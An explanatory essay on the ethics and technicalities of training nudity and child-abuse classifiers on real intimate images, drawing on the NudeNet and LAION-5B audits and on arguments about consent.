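# Using real intimate images to train nudity detectors: the ethical case for and against

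## What does a nudity classifier do, and why is it trained on pictures of real people?

A nudity classifier is a computer program that scores how likely a picture is to show nudity or sexual activity. Social networks use these programs to screen uploads, and companies that build image generators use them to keep sexual pictures out of their products. Developers usually train the program on a nudity dataset, a collection of labeled pictures, instead of writing rules for what a naked body looks like. Training adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels.

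Most of these pictures are photographs of real people. Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues found in *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (2025) that researchers typically scrape them from the internet. The usual defence, known as the harm-reduction argument, is that the resulting classifier prevents more harm than the use of the pictures causes. Whether that is true depends partly on ethics and partly on technical facts, such as what these programs can detect, how often they err and what other tools could do instead.

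### How developers build and test a classifier

Developers start by collecting both nude and ordinary pictures. The ordinary ones matter as much as the nudes, because a program trained only on nudes and landscapes will probably misclassify pictures of swimwear, wrestling and babies.

People then label the pictures, and they have to decide where one category ends and the next begins. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (Akyon and Temizel, 2023) compared three research datasets that each used a different set of labels. One had two labels, "safe" and "adult". Another added "sexy" as a middle category. The third had five labels, including "sexy" and two for drawn pictures. The "sexy" label covered some explicit nudity in one dataset and none in the other. A classifier reproduces the distinctions its labellers made, so two nudity classifiers may detect somewhat different things.

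Training comes next. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values. It computes a score for each picture in a batch. The training procedure compares the scores with the labels, shifts the values slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. Akyon and Temizel used batches of 256 pictures and ran through each dataset six times.

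To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a picture. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns both a score for each category of harmful content and a yes-or-no flag.

Finally, the developers test the program on a separate set of labelled pictures that played no part in training. The separation is essential. A network can fit its training pictures so closely that it scores them almost perfectly and still fails on new ones. Copies are a particular nuisance here, since the same photograph can sit in both sets unnoticed and inflate the result. OpenAI (2026) gives the removal of duplicates its own section in the model card for its newest classifier. (A model card is a public document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails.)

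### Precision, recall and false positives

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain nudity. The classifier flags 110, and 90 of those contain nudity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not nude | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of nude pictures that the classifier flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are nude (90 out of 110, or 82%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the classifier flags (20 out of 900, or 2.2%).

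Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the classifier flags fewer harmless pictures and misses more nude ones. Lowering it does the reverse. Which error is worse depends on how the classifier is used. A missed picture may leave a victim unprotected, while a false flag may lead to an innocent user losing an account, or just waste a reviewer's time.

Precision also depends on how common nude pictures are among those being classified, which many readers of test results miss. In the invented test, one picture in ten was nude. On a platform where only one upload in a thousand is nude, 100,000 uploads would include 100 nude pictures, and the same classifier would flag 90 of them, as before. It would also flag 2.2% of the other 99,900, or about 2,220 harmless pictures. Precision would drop from 82% to roughly 4% with no change to the classifier, so a precision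 figure is of little use without the mix of pictures it was measured on. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by an organisation that builds open-source safety tools, praises OpenAI's model card for explaining this gap between test sets and real traffic.

Better precision can still matter a great deal in practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Each flag would then be nearly twice as likely to be right, and human reviewers would have about half as many pictures to open.

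### Where classifiers are used

The most familiar use is moderating uploads. A platform runs each new picture through a classifier and blocks it, hides it behind a warning or sends it to a human reviewer. Many platforms buy this service from outside firms. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 200 businesses use the main commercial tools. It also notes that standards differ between regions and communities, so a picture that one service must remove may be acceptable on another.

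Companies that build image generators use classifiers at an earlier stage, to try to filter sexual pictures out of training data, because a generator trained on such pictures is better able to produce them. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, a policy statement from the generative model developer Runway, lists classifiers among the tools that keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of the company's training data. OpenAI describes similar filtering in a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website.

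The remaining use is checking what a generator produces before the user receives it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, came with a safety checker for this purpose. OpenAI tested its Images 2.0 generator in "thinking" mode with 6,944 attempts, using prompts it had written to draw out forbidden pictures. Of these attempts, 464 produced a picture that broke OpenAI's rules, and its checks detected 406 of those pictures, a recall of 87.5%. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the figures do not describe ordinary use.

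### Nudity, nonconsensual images and child abuse material

Detecting nudity and detecting abuse are separate tasks, though writers on this subject often treat them as one. The harm-reduction argument looks stronger or weaker depending on which one a classifier actually detects.

Adult nudity is the simplest target. It is lawful in many settings, and a platform that removes it is mostly enforcing its own rules. Except in borderline cases, a viewer can also recognize it from the picture alone.

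A nonconsensual intimate image is a real or generated intimate picture made or shared without the consent of the person shown. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) adds that the person must be a real, identifiable adult. The definition depends on consent, which no classifier can read from the picture. People also struggle to judge consent, even with some context. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 1,526 conversations in which users of the social network X requested and received intimate imagery. In 1,469 of them, the user wrote about the person shown as someone other than themselves. This strongly suggests a lack of consent, but the researchers could not determine consent in any individual case.

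The wider term for this conduct is image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), which means making or sharing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to. The law covers this conduct unevenly. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales it is an offence to create such an image, share it or threaten to share it. US federal law prohibits distribution but leaves creation and possession to the states.

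Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of sexual images of people under 18. A child cannot consent, so the deciding fact is age. Some legal definitions also cover wholly synthetic pictures that show no real child. For researchers, the most important difference from adult nudes is that possessing CSAM is itself a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. In many countries a university group can download adult nudes with little legal risk, but it cannot do the same with CSAM, whatever its intentions.

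### Hash matching and the images it cannot find

Platforms can also find abusive pictures through hash matching, which needs no training photographs. Software converts a picture into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of images already identified as abusive. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashes, which still match after someone has resized or compressed the file. Child-protection bodies, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, maintain the lists for CSAM. A platform that uses such a list holds only the fingerprints and never needs the original pictures.

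Hash matching also works for adult victims. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided to recommend the technique to certain services in its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, and it names StopNCII as the leading database. For nonconsensual images, a hash list has an advantage over a classifier because someone has already reported the lack of consent, which the picture itself doesn't show.

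The weakness of a hash list is that it can only match images somebody has already found. It misses novel images, meaning abusive pictures that are on no list yet, so only a classifier, a user report or a human reviewer can catch them. ROOST attributes the growing supply of such images to sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures), sadistic online exploitation and generative AI. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) stresses that novel images are also the most likely to show a child who is still being abused.

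This is why platforms that can afford it run both hash matching and a classifier. OpenAI, for instance, matches uploads against hashes of known CSAM and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for new material. The case for classifiers should rest mainly on images that aren't yet on a list, because hash matching can detect listed ones without any nudity dataset.

### Why developers want real photographs

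The first reason to train on real photographs is their variety. They differ in posture, lighting, skin tone, clothing, background and how much of the frame a person fills, and a classifier tends to fail on combinations missing from its training set. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) used a test set of 400 nude and 400 ordinary photographs, which it describes as difficult for these reasons. Bao and colleagues argue that legal restrictions and regional differences make varied samples hard to collect, and that the shortage produces biased detection.

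CSAM detection is the clearest example of what a developer loses by training on substitutes for the real images. François and colleagues describe two ways to build a classifier for novel CSAM. The first is to train it on confirmed abuse images. The second is to combine a nudity classifier with an age estimator and flag images that score high for nudity and low for age. The combined method avoids training on illegal material, but it misses abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. It also brings photographs of naked adults into child protection, because they are used to train the nudity classifier.

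Developers also need real images for testing, which the public debate tends to overlook. Even if a classifier could be trained entirely on substitutes, its developer would not know its recall on real abuse images without testing it on them. Mai and colleagues describe this problem for tools that detect CSAM-generating models. Researchers cannot lawfully test these tools on real CSAM, so they use stand-in data, and it is unclear whether good results carry over. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review, likewise finds that legal restrictions force researchers to rely on collections curated by police or on stand-ins from related fields.

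Real test images can expose failures that don't show up in an overall score. OpenAI evaluated its new classifier on access-controlled data from past NCMEC cases and broke the results down by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. This serious gap in protection would be very hard to measure with confidence on invented pictures.

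Researchers also want shared test sets, because they can compare two programs only by running both on the same pictures. Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues, in *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*, list benchmarking, along with training and testing, as a reason for needing nude datasets. This need is awkward because sharing a benchmark normally gives more people copies of the pictures.

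A new project may not need new photographs. In one of Akyon and Temizel's experiments, a network trained on one dataset and tested on another did about as well as the same type of network trained on the second dataset itself. The two networks scored 0.893 and 0.886 respectively on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Akyon and Temizel found results across their networks so close that they judged performance on the existing datasets to be saturated and called for a more finely labelled benchmark. For ordinary adult nudity, more pictures of a similar kind may therefore add little. The case for real images is stronger where the target is rare, varied or illegal to hold, and where nobody yet knows how well the classifier works.

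Developers use intimate pictures of real people to make a nudity classifier accurate and to check its accuracy, and most of those people never agreed to this use. Without the pictures, abuse may go undetected, but using them without asking takes from some people the control over their own images that the software is supposed to protect for others.

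## How have nude-image datasets been built, and what has been found in them?

To scrape pictures for a nudity dataset, researchers run a program that downloads them in bulk from sources they choose, such as pornography sites, forums or search results. They can do this without contacting the people shown.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain nude-image datasets easily. In 2018 a DataTurks blog post compared nudity detectors from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai on a set of "safe" and "nude" pictures. Eden (2018), in *Nudity detection in AI*, describes reading the post and downloading the pictures. He had once moderated nudity for Vodafone, sorting customers' photos by hand, and was curious about what pictures detectors were now trained on.

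### A review of 153 research papers

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from Cintaqia and colleagues, who reviewed 153 computer science papers. They searched by keyword and kept papers that had appeared at a computer science venue and used a dataset containing nude images that were real rather than generated. They then annotated each paper by hand, recording details such as how many nude images its researchers had collected, how those researchers framed their work and how they treated the images.

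The same team, McDonald, Qin and colleagues, listed their search terms in the slides for a 2024 workshop talk, *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*. Searching for "pornographic images" with "machine learning" produced 899 of the 2,048 hits, and searching for the dataset name "NudeNet" produced 76. The team had 364 papers at that stage, before finishing the review. Most of the six searches were for work on detecting or filtering nudity, so the review probably covers other uses of nude pictures less well. It also can't cover companies that never publish their methods.

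Almost two-thirds of the papers introduced a new dataset of nude images, roughly 100 in total. About 20 of these had no stated source, so readers cannot judge who might be in the pictures. Other researchers took their images from a search engine, unspecified "public social networks", a large discussion site and an anonymous message board. Cintaqia and colleagues note that people often post nonconsensual intimate images on these platforms. Some of the pictures in the datasets were therefore probably posted without consent.

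Some researchers deliberately sought abusive content, taking pictures from sexual-violence forums that the host site has since banned. One project used images described as coming from hidden cameras. A few papers paired words for young people with sexual search terms, criteria loose enough that the results could have included minors. A developer who wants to detect hidden-camera pictures has an obvious reason to want examples of them, which is the simplest form of the harm-reduction argument, but the people in those pictures are also the least likely to have consented.

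More than half of the papers, including some at top-tier venues, printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces uncensored. The harm-reduction argument for this is very weak. Printing training images doesn't make a classifier more accurate, and McDonald and colleagues judged such examples usually unnecessary. Printed examples are also hard to withdraw, because publishers keep papers available indefinitely and readers download them.

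Labelling also spreads the pictures, though less visibly. A quarter of the papers described a need for manual labelling, which in some cases included marking body parts or naming particular sexual acts. These papers were vague about who did this work and gave no details of any protection against annotators passing the images on. If a research group hires outside workers, people with no connection to the project may see the pictures and, without safeguards, may keep them.

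Only five of the 153 papers released their new datasets to the public, but any number of strangers can copy each one. The history of NudeNet shows how widely a single dataset can spread.

None of the papers discussed whether the people shown had consented. Most described neither protection against leaks nor a plan for deleting the images afterwards. Cintaqia and colleagues saw almost no difference between how researchers handled nude images and how they handled any other dataset.

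The figures on storage and deletion cover only what researchers reported, and may understate what they did. A team may well have encrypted its files and later deleted them without mentioning it in an eight-page paper. Anyone can check the printed images and the public releases directly. When a paper doesn't mention consent, that is fairly strong evidence that the team didn't obtain it, since a team that had obtained consent for thousands of nude photographs would have had every reason to say so.

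The reviewers' position hardened over time. In the 2024 slides, McDonald and colleagues accepted that there was no better solution than scraping at the time and asked researchers to do it more carefully. They also said some of the work had been unnecessary, because a group that only needs to detect nudity can use a pretrained classifier, a finished program that others can run without seeing its training images. By 2025, Cintaqia and colleagues were asking the machine learning community to stop using nude images without consent, and they described researchers' distribution of such images as a form of image-based sexual abuse.

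To avoid adding to the problem, the team took steps to make the papers in its sample harder to find and withheld links to the public datasets it came across, except for large, well-known ones. It also began notifying publishers, including the engineering and computing societies IEEE and ACM, because some published papers contained known abuse images.

### NudeNet

NudeNet, a widely shared nudity dataset, held more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography sites. From June 2019, anyone could download it from a site for sharing academic data. NudeNet is also the name of a classifier trained on those images, and many people used the classifier without downloading the dataset.

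In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child abuse, examined the images. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, it reported finding nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abusive or exploitative material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims C3P could already identify or recognise from earlier cases, including Canadian and American survivors. In one category of explicit images, nearly 70 showed children who had not reached puberty, or appeared not to have, and over 130 showed older minors.

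C3P's category is somewhat wider than CSAM because it also includes exploitative pictures and "other harmful and abusive material". Some of the 680 images may therefore be legal to possess in some countries, but many would clearly be illegal, and some showed sexual acts.

The search combined image-matching software with manual review. It covered only abuse material that C3P had already encountered, so other abuse images in the dataset could have gone undetected. The count of 680 is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be higher by an unknown amount.

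The count of 680 also excludes adults, because C3P protects children and searched only for images of minors. Given where the pictures came from, the dataset may also contain many nonconsensual images of adults. Checking it against a database of images reported by adult victims, such as StopNCII's, could at least establish a minimum number.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used the dataset or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. C3P does not report choosing the 50 at random, so these proportions may not hold for the full set.

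The difference between those two groups matters legally. Researchers who downloaded the dataset had abuse images on their computers. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, observes that they could not have known this without looking, and that possession would still technically be a crime. Researchers who ran the finished classifier held no images, but they depended on a program trained with pictures of abused children, and most had probably never asked what was in the training set.

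Mark Russo, an independent developer, discovered the abuse material in NudeNet by accident. He was building an app that detects nudity on the user's own device, and he unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive to benchmark the app, believing it was a reputable research dataset containing only adults. Google's automated systems detected abuse material, and on July 31, 2025 he lost his email of 14 years and the services that ran his apps. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he appealed the same day and explained where the images had come from, but lost that appeal and a second one.

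Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, and to C3P. His tip led to C3P's investigation, and the hosting site removed the dataset after C3P sent a notice. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked about it, and admitted that it should have recognised during its review that the upload was not malicious.

By then the dataset had been available for about six years, and hundreds of academic works had referred to it or to its classifier. Yet the only person known to have prompted an investigation was a lone developer who had set off a scanner. After his experience, someone who finds a copy of NudeNet on an old hard drive may reasonably wonder whether reporting it is safe.

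Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable". This seems right for the images C3P already had on record, since whoever released NudeNet could have first asked a child-protection body to check it against a fingerprint list. That check would not have shown whether the adults in the images had consented.

### Two earlier audits

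Other datasets had failed similar inspections before NudeNet. The two best-known were general image collections whose creators were not seeking nude images.

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers gathered through image search engines, and it did much to start the modern boom in image recognition. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published a census of its most widely used portion in *Large Image Datasets*. They used software to estimate, among other things, the age and gender of the people shown and the likelihood of nudity, then inspected the categories that stood out. They found pornographic pictures, and voyeuristic ones taken without the subject's knowledge, in a dataset that thousands of laboratories had treated as a neutral benchmark. They also criticised another collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, for its offensive labels. The MIT researchers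 who had created that collection withdrew it the same year and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it.

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the open web, each with a caption, which makes it several hundred times larger than ImageNet. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled it from a public web index. LAION distributed no pictures, so developers who wanted to train on the dataset ran a program that followed the links and saved whatever it found. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained their model on parts of the dataset.

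According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), LAION's lead engineer wrote in 2021 that the organisation had tried to remove illegal material but could not guarantee that all of it was gone. In August 2022, someone reported an entry that appeared to relate to paedophilia, and a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later. The AI researcher Alex Champandard then found another entry with a suspicious caption and tipped off David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

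Thiel faced an awkward constraint, since his team could not lawfully look at the images it was trying to count. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes a combination of four techniques that got around this:

- Perceptual hash matching, with Microsoft's PhotoDNA.
- Cryptographic hash matching, which recognises only an exact copy of a known file.
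- A nearest-neighbour search. Software had already converted each picture in the dataset into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, so Thiel could look for entries close to a confirmed match.
- Machine learning classifiers, to pick out likely candidates.

The search began with entries that LAION's own safety classifier had marked as not safe for work. Thiel sent those links to PhotoDNA, and C3P, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries. That is a little over half a percent of the dataset.

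Running a nudity classifier first made it practical to audit a dataset of billions of images, because it left few enough for the other tools to handle. It also limited the audit, because any abuse image that the classifier scored as harmless would never have reached PhotoDNA.

LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023 and began its own search. Two child-protection bodies, C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, gave it 14 million and 2.2 million fingerprints of known material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION (2024) reports that it could remove every matching link without opening any of them. The two investigations produced three different figures.

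| Figure | Whose count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Thiel | Entries suspected of being CSAM |
| 1,008 | Thiel | Suspected entries that an outside body confirmed |
| 2,236 | LAION | Links that matched a fingerprint list, many probably dead by 2024 |

Thiel and LAION disagree about whether the links were undercounted or overcounted. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel calls the report's total "inherently a significant undercount", because the fingerprint lists are incomplete, many links had gone dead, the original images were unavailable and the safety classifier made mistakes. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of such links.

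LAION's figure is an upper limit on the number of matches to listed material that were still live, but it leaves out novel images. LAION also matched on web addresses and exact file fingerprints, so it could have missed resized or re-saved copies of known images. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 exact fingerprints Thiel supplied matched anything in LAION's records. Thiel's claim that his own count is too low is more convincing than LAION's claim that its figure is an upper limit, although neither side can say how far off Thiel's count is.

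Even 3,226 entries is less than one in a million of those in LAION-5B, whereas about one in a thousand of NudeNet's images were found by C3P to be abusive. The two audits used different methods and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but those differences can't fully explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. People who set out to collect nude images draw heavily on the parts of the web where abuse images are most common. NudeNet is therefore a better guide than LAION-5B to the risk of building new nudity datasets.

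Thiel's audit did not include a count of nonconsensual intimate images of adults, though he notes that the dataset contained them and that their legal status varies more from place to place. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, so similar images might exist in other public datasets.

### What happened to LAION-5B

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version with about 5.5 billion entries, in two editions. For the first, LAION removed the 2,236 matching links and about 65 million more entries that had both a very high nudity score and suspicious words in the caption. For the second, it set a much lower threshold and removed 176 million entries to exclude most sexual content of any kind. Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading either edition.

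LAION also removed so many harmless entries to hide which links led to abuse images. If it had deleted only the abusive links, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have identified them by comparing the two versions, a danger 404 Media raised when the dataset was first taken down. Because the 2,236 links were removed along with tens of millions of harmless ones, the comparison is far less useful to an offender, although one with good classifiers could probably still narrow it down.

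LAION also removed 399 links at the request of Human Rights Watch, which had reported that they led to private information about children. The linked pictures were neither sexual nor illegal, and LAION could confirm the privacy problem for only some of them.

The organisation complained that it learned of the problem from Bloomberg only a day before publication, weeks or months after Stanford had found the first images. It argues that earlier notice would have let it remove the dataset sooner. The complaint is fair, but the organisation had itself left a user's report unanswered for seven months.

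Thiel began the study hoping to remove abusive material from such datasets, but by the end he doubted that cleaning them was worth the effort. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", perhaps with some copies kept for research.

### How abuse material gets into scraped data

Abuse images appear on mainstream websites as well as in hidden parts of the internet. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* traced the known CSAM in LAION-5B to a wide range of sources, including mainstream social networks and popular adult video sites. In 2022 Facebook alone sent NCMEC more than 21 million reports of suspected material. A program that copies large parts of the public web, or of its pornography, will copy some of this material too. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at the child-safety organisation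 Thorn, said this will happen "if you hoover up a ton of the Internet".

These datasets are too large to check by eye. At two seconds per picture, one person would need almost 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, to look through NudeNet, and more than 350 years without a break to look through LAION-5B. Even then, a reviewer could not reliably tell a 17-year-old from an adult or judge consent from the picture alone, and scraped files seldom come with records of age or consent.

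Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic researcher at Purdue University, studies hands, which can help to identify offenders in abuse images. Adult forums would give her many examples, and she is better placed than most academics to handle the material because she is deputised by local police and works in a secure law enforcement facility. But she told 404 Media that she would never scrape those forums because, despite the site's own age rule, she cannot verify that the people who post there are over 18.

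LAION filtered its data with an image-recognition model before release, but Thiel faulted it for apparently doing so without consulting child-safety experts. LAION now concludes that even the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and urges anyone building a dataset from the web to obtain fingerprint lists from child-protection bodies.

Large AI companies have begun to scan their training data in this way, though the results, such as Amazon's, can be hard to interpret. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company flagged hundreds of thousands of items, almost all from outside sources, while checking data for its AI models in 2025. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 the year before.

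Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, although journalists and lawmakers took those figures for months as a sign that AI was generating abuse images in enormous numbers. Amazon had been matching its training data against fingerprints of known abuse material, and it had set the matching so loosely that, by its own account, a high percentage of the hits were false. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how much abuse material was in the data.

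Amazon's reports show how little it knew about where its data came from. The company said it had no details of origin that could support an investigation, so NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Pfefferkorn adds that, according to NCMEC, they lacked even the file or its fingerprint. Other companies made only a handful of reports between them but included enough detail for the police to follow up. Amazon did keep the flagged items out of its training, while the makers of NudeNet and LAION-5B failed to keep such material out. But once a scraper has discarded a picture's source, finding the picture in the dataset does little for the child, because nobody can trace where it is still online or who put it there.

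### Copies that outlive a takedown

Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads from that source but doesn't remove existing copies. Researchers who had downloaded NudeNet before the academic file-sharing site removed it still had their copies, and many may not have heard about the removal. LAION could only urge people to delete the old dataset or use the new one to clean it. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that this is especially difficult when no central body hosts the pictures, as with LAION-5B.

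When a dataset consists of links, each user's copy contains only the images that were still online when that user downloaded them. If a child-protection body gets an abuse image taken offline, the link stops working for future users, but anyone who already downloaded the image still has it. Older copies are therefore likely to contain more abuse material than newer ones. Thiel's report concluded that even a copy downloaded in late 2023 would contain thousands of illegal images.

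People also extract smaller sets from a dataset, print samples from it in papers and train models on it. Each subset, paper and model has its own hosts and users, and the person shown would have to find and pursue every one. With NudeNet, a removal notice to the hosting site had no effect on the classifier that 29 of C3P's 50 projects relied on.

Models are the hardest part of this to recall. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a major hosting platform around the time of LAION's re-release, about eight months after the audit. The model had been free to download until then, and people who had saved copies could keep using and sharing them.

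## Is it wrong to use someone's intimate image without asking?

The people in these datasets almost never had a chance to refuse. Critics argue that using their pictures without asking was wrong in itself, even if none leaked. If the critics are right, encrypted drives and prompt deletion make the practice less dangerous but not acceptable.

### The argument from consent

The argument has three premises:

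1. People have a claim to control who sees and uses sexual images of them.
2. Agreeing to one use of an image does not amount to agreeing to every other use.
3. A good research aim does not cancel the claim.

If all three are true, a developer who trains a nudity classifier on a stranger's intimate photograph wrongs that stranger, even if the classifier works well and the stranger never finds out.

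The philosopher Claire Benn defends the first premise in detail in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025), although her subject is fake sexual images of real people. She starts by separating an act from a picture of it. Giving evidence in court is permissible, but photographing a witness in a British courtroom is a crime. War crimes are wrong, but photographing them is often right. Whether a sexual picture is permissible must therefore depend on something other than the act, and Benn argues that it depends on the consent of the person shown. A couple who have sex in a holiday rental do nothing wrong, but an owner who films them with a hidden camera wrongs them.

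Benn considers privacy as an alternative explanation and finds that it depends on consent too. People often give up privacy, to partners and doctors for example, and the loss is a violation only when they haven't agreed to it.

Benn also describes two connections between a picture and the person it is "of": the picture resembles them, and the camera recorded light from their body. The second connection holds even if the person might not recognise themselves because the photograph is blurred or taken from the neck down. This matters for datasets because cropping out faces is an obvious way to try to make them acceptable. Benn holds that a person's claim is stronger the more the picture resembles them, so cropping weakens the claim but does not remove it.

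However, Benn's conclusion is about making pornography. She draws on a definition under which an image is pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to treat it as pornography, and a classifier's training set has no such audience. She also suggests that other uses of a person's image may need consent, such as advertising a product or illustrating a news story about obesity. Neither use is sexual, so her argument could plausibly extend to classifiers. That is an inference, though, and a defender of the datasets could reply that an advertisement, unlike a classifier, shows the picture to the public.

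The second premise is easier to accept. Benn treats the sexual act, the recording and the distribution as separate steps that each need consent. Researchers who photograph volunteers treat consent similarly. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes three face datasets whose makers obtained informed consent under terms of use that prohibited redistribution. Volunteers who agreed to those terms had not agreed to every use someone might later make of their photographs.

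Consent given years ago may also not cover a new use. In MIT Technology Review's *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (2026), Stephen Casper, who researches deepfakes at MIT, argues that using pornography consenting adults made ten years ago against the expectations they reasonably had at the time is "kind of … nonconsensual", even if the law allows it.

Not every new use of an intimate image needs new permission. Someone who buys a book of nude photographs, for example, can lend it to a friend without asking the models. Critics therefore have to explain why training a detector is a different kind of use. The best explanation is probably that most people who posed for or posted a picture could not have foreseen its use in training, and that they can't undo that use by taking the picture down.

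The third premise allows that research can sometimes justify using a picture without consent. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an emergency acts rightly but still owes the friend an apology, because the emergency outweighed the promise without cancelling it. Similarly, a classifier might prevent enough abuse to justify using a picture without asking, but the person shown would still have a complaint. The developer would still owe them something, such as using no more pictures than necessary, keeping the pictures secure and deleting them afterwards. Most of the papers that Cintaqia and colleagues reviewed mention no such precautions.

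### Five ways of using a picture

"Using" a nude image can mean at least five different acts, though people on both sides talk about it as if it were one. A person might reasonably object to some of these acts much more than to others.

| Act | Who gains access | IBSA on the usual definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the image | The research team | Disputed |
| Having people view and label it | The labellers | Disputed, but arguably yes |
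| Training on it | Nobody new | Not named, and hard to fit |
| Passing the dataset on | Everyone who receives a copy | Yes |
| Printing it in a paper | Every reader | Yes |

The usual definition of image-based sexual abuse, such as the Social Science Research Council's, covers creating, distributing or threatening to distribute intimate images without consent, regardless of motive. It therefore applies to researchers who print a nude photograph or release a dataset of such images without consent. McDonald and colleagues told researchers that redistributing such a dataset is nonconsensual distribution of intimate content. Commercial pornography is the least clear case, because the performer usually agreed to let someone distribute the images widely, and some people would call an unauthorised copy piracy rather than abuse.

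Labelling is harder to classify. Cintaqia and colleagues count it as further dissemination. The survey wording in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* supports them. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked people whether anyone had "posted, sent, or showed" a nude or sexual image of them without permission, and a project leader who shows such images to paid labellers without permission does that. A defender could compare labellers to hospital staff, who see naked patients under a duty of confidentiality. The comparison would be more convincing if the papers had said who the labellers were and what rules bound them.

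The critics have not been entirely consistent about whether collecting intimate images perpetuates abuse. In a two-page conference summary, Cintaqia and colleagues wrote that both collecting and distributing these images perpetuate image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), but in the abstract of their position paper they said this only about distribution. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Umbach and colleagues did count stealing an image from a device or online account as a form of abuse, which would cover a collector who broke into someone's account but not one who copied an open web page.

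Training is the furthest from the definition of image-based sexual abuse. Nobody receives the existing picture, and a classifier produces a score instead of a new picture. Applying the term to training would stretch it to cover almost any unwanted use of a sexual picture, and would make it less useful to victims who need to describe what an ex-partner or a blackmailer did. Training could still be wrong for the reasons in the consent argument, but it would be a different wrong.

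A developer can't train on a picture unless somebody has collected it, so anyone who defends training must usually defend collecting too. Training doesn't require printing or releasing the pictures, so a defence of training doesn't justify either.

### Four kinds of picture

How strong a person's complaint is also depends on what they agreed to before the researcher arrived.

| Picture | Agreed to the recording | Agreed to publication | Agreed to research use |
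|---|---|---|---|
| A performer's commercial film | Usually | Usually | No |
| A selfie posted openly | Yes | Yes, for some audience | No |
| A leaked private photograph | Usually | No | No |
| A hidden-camera picture | No | No | No |

The performer's film is the easiest case to defend. She was paid, she knew strangers would watch, and her contract may cover new technology. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told MIT Technology Review that some older contracts let the publisher use the content with any technology that exists or is discovered later, though performers signed them when the next new technology was the DVD.

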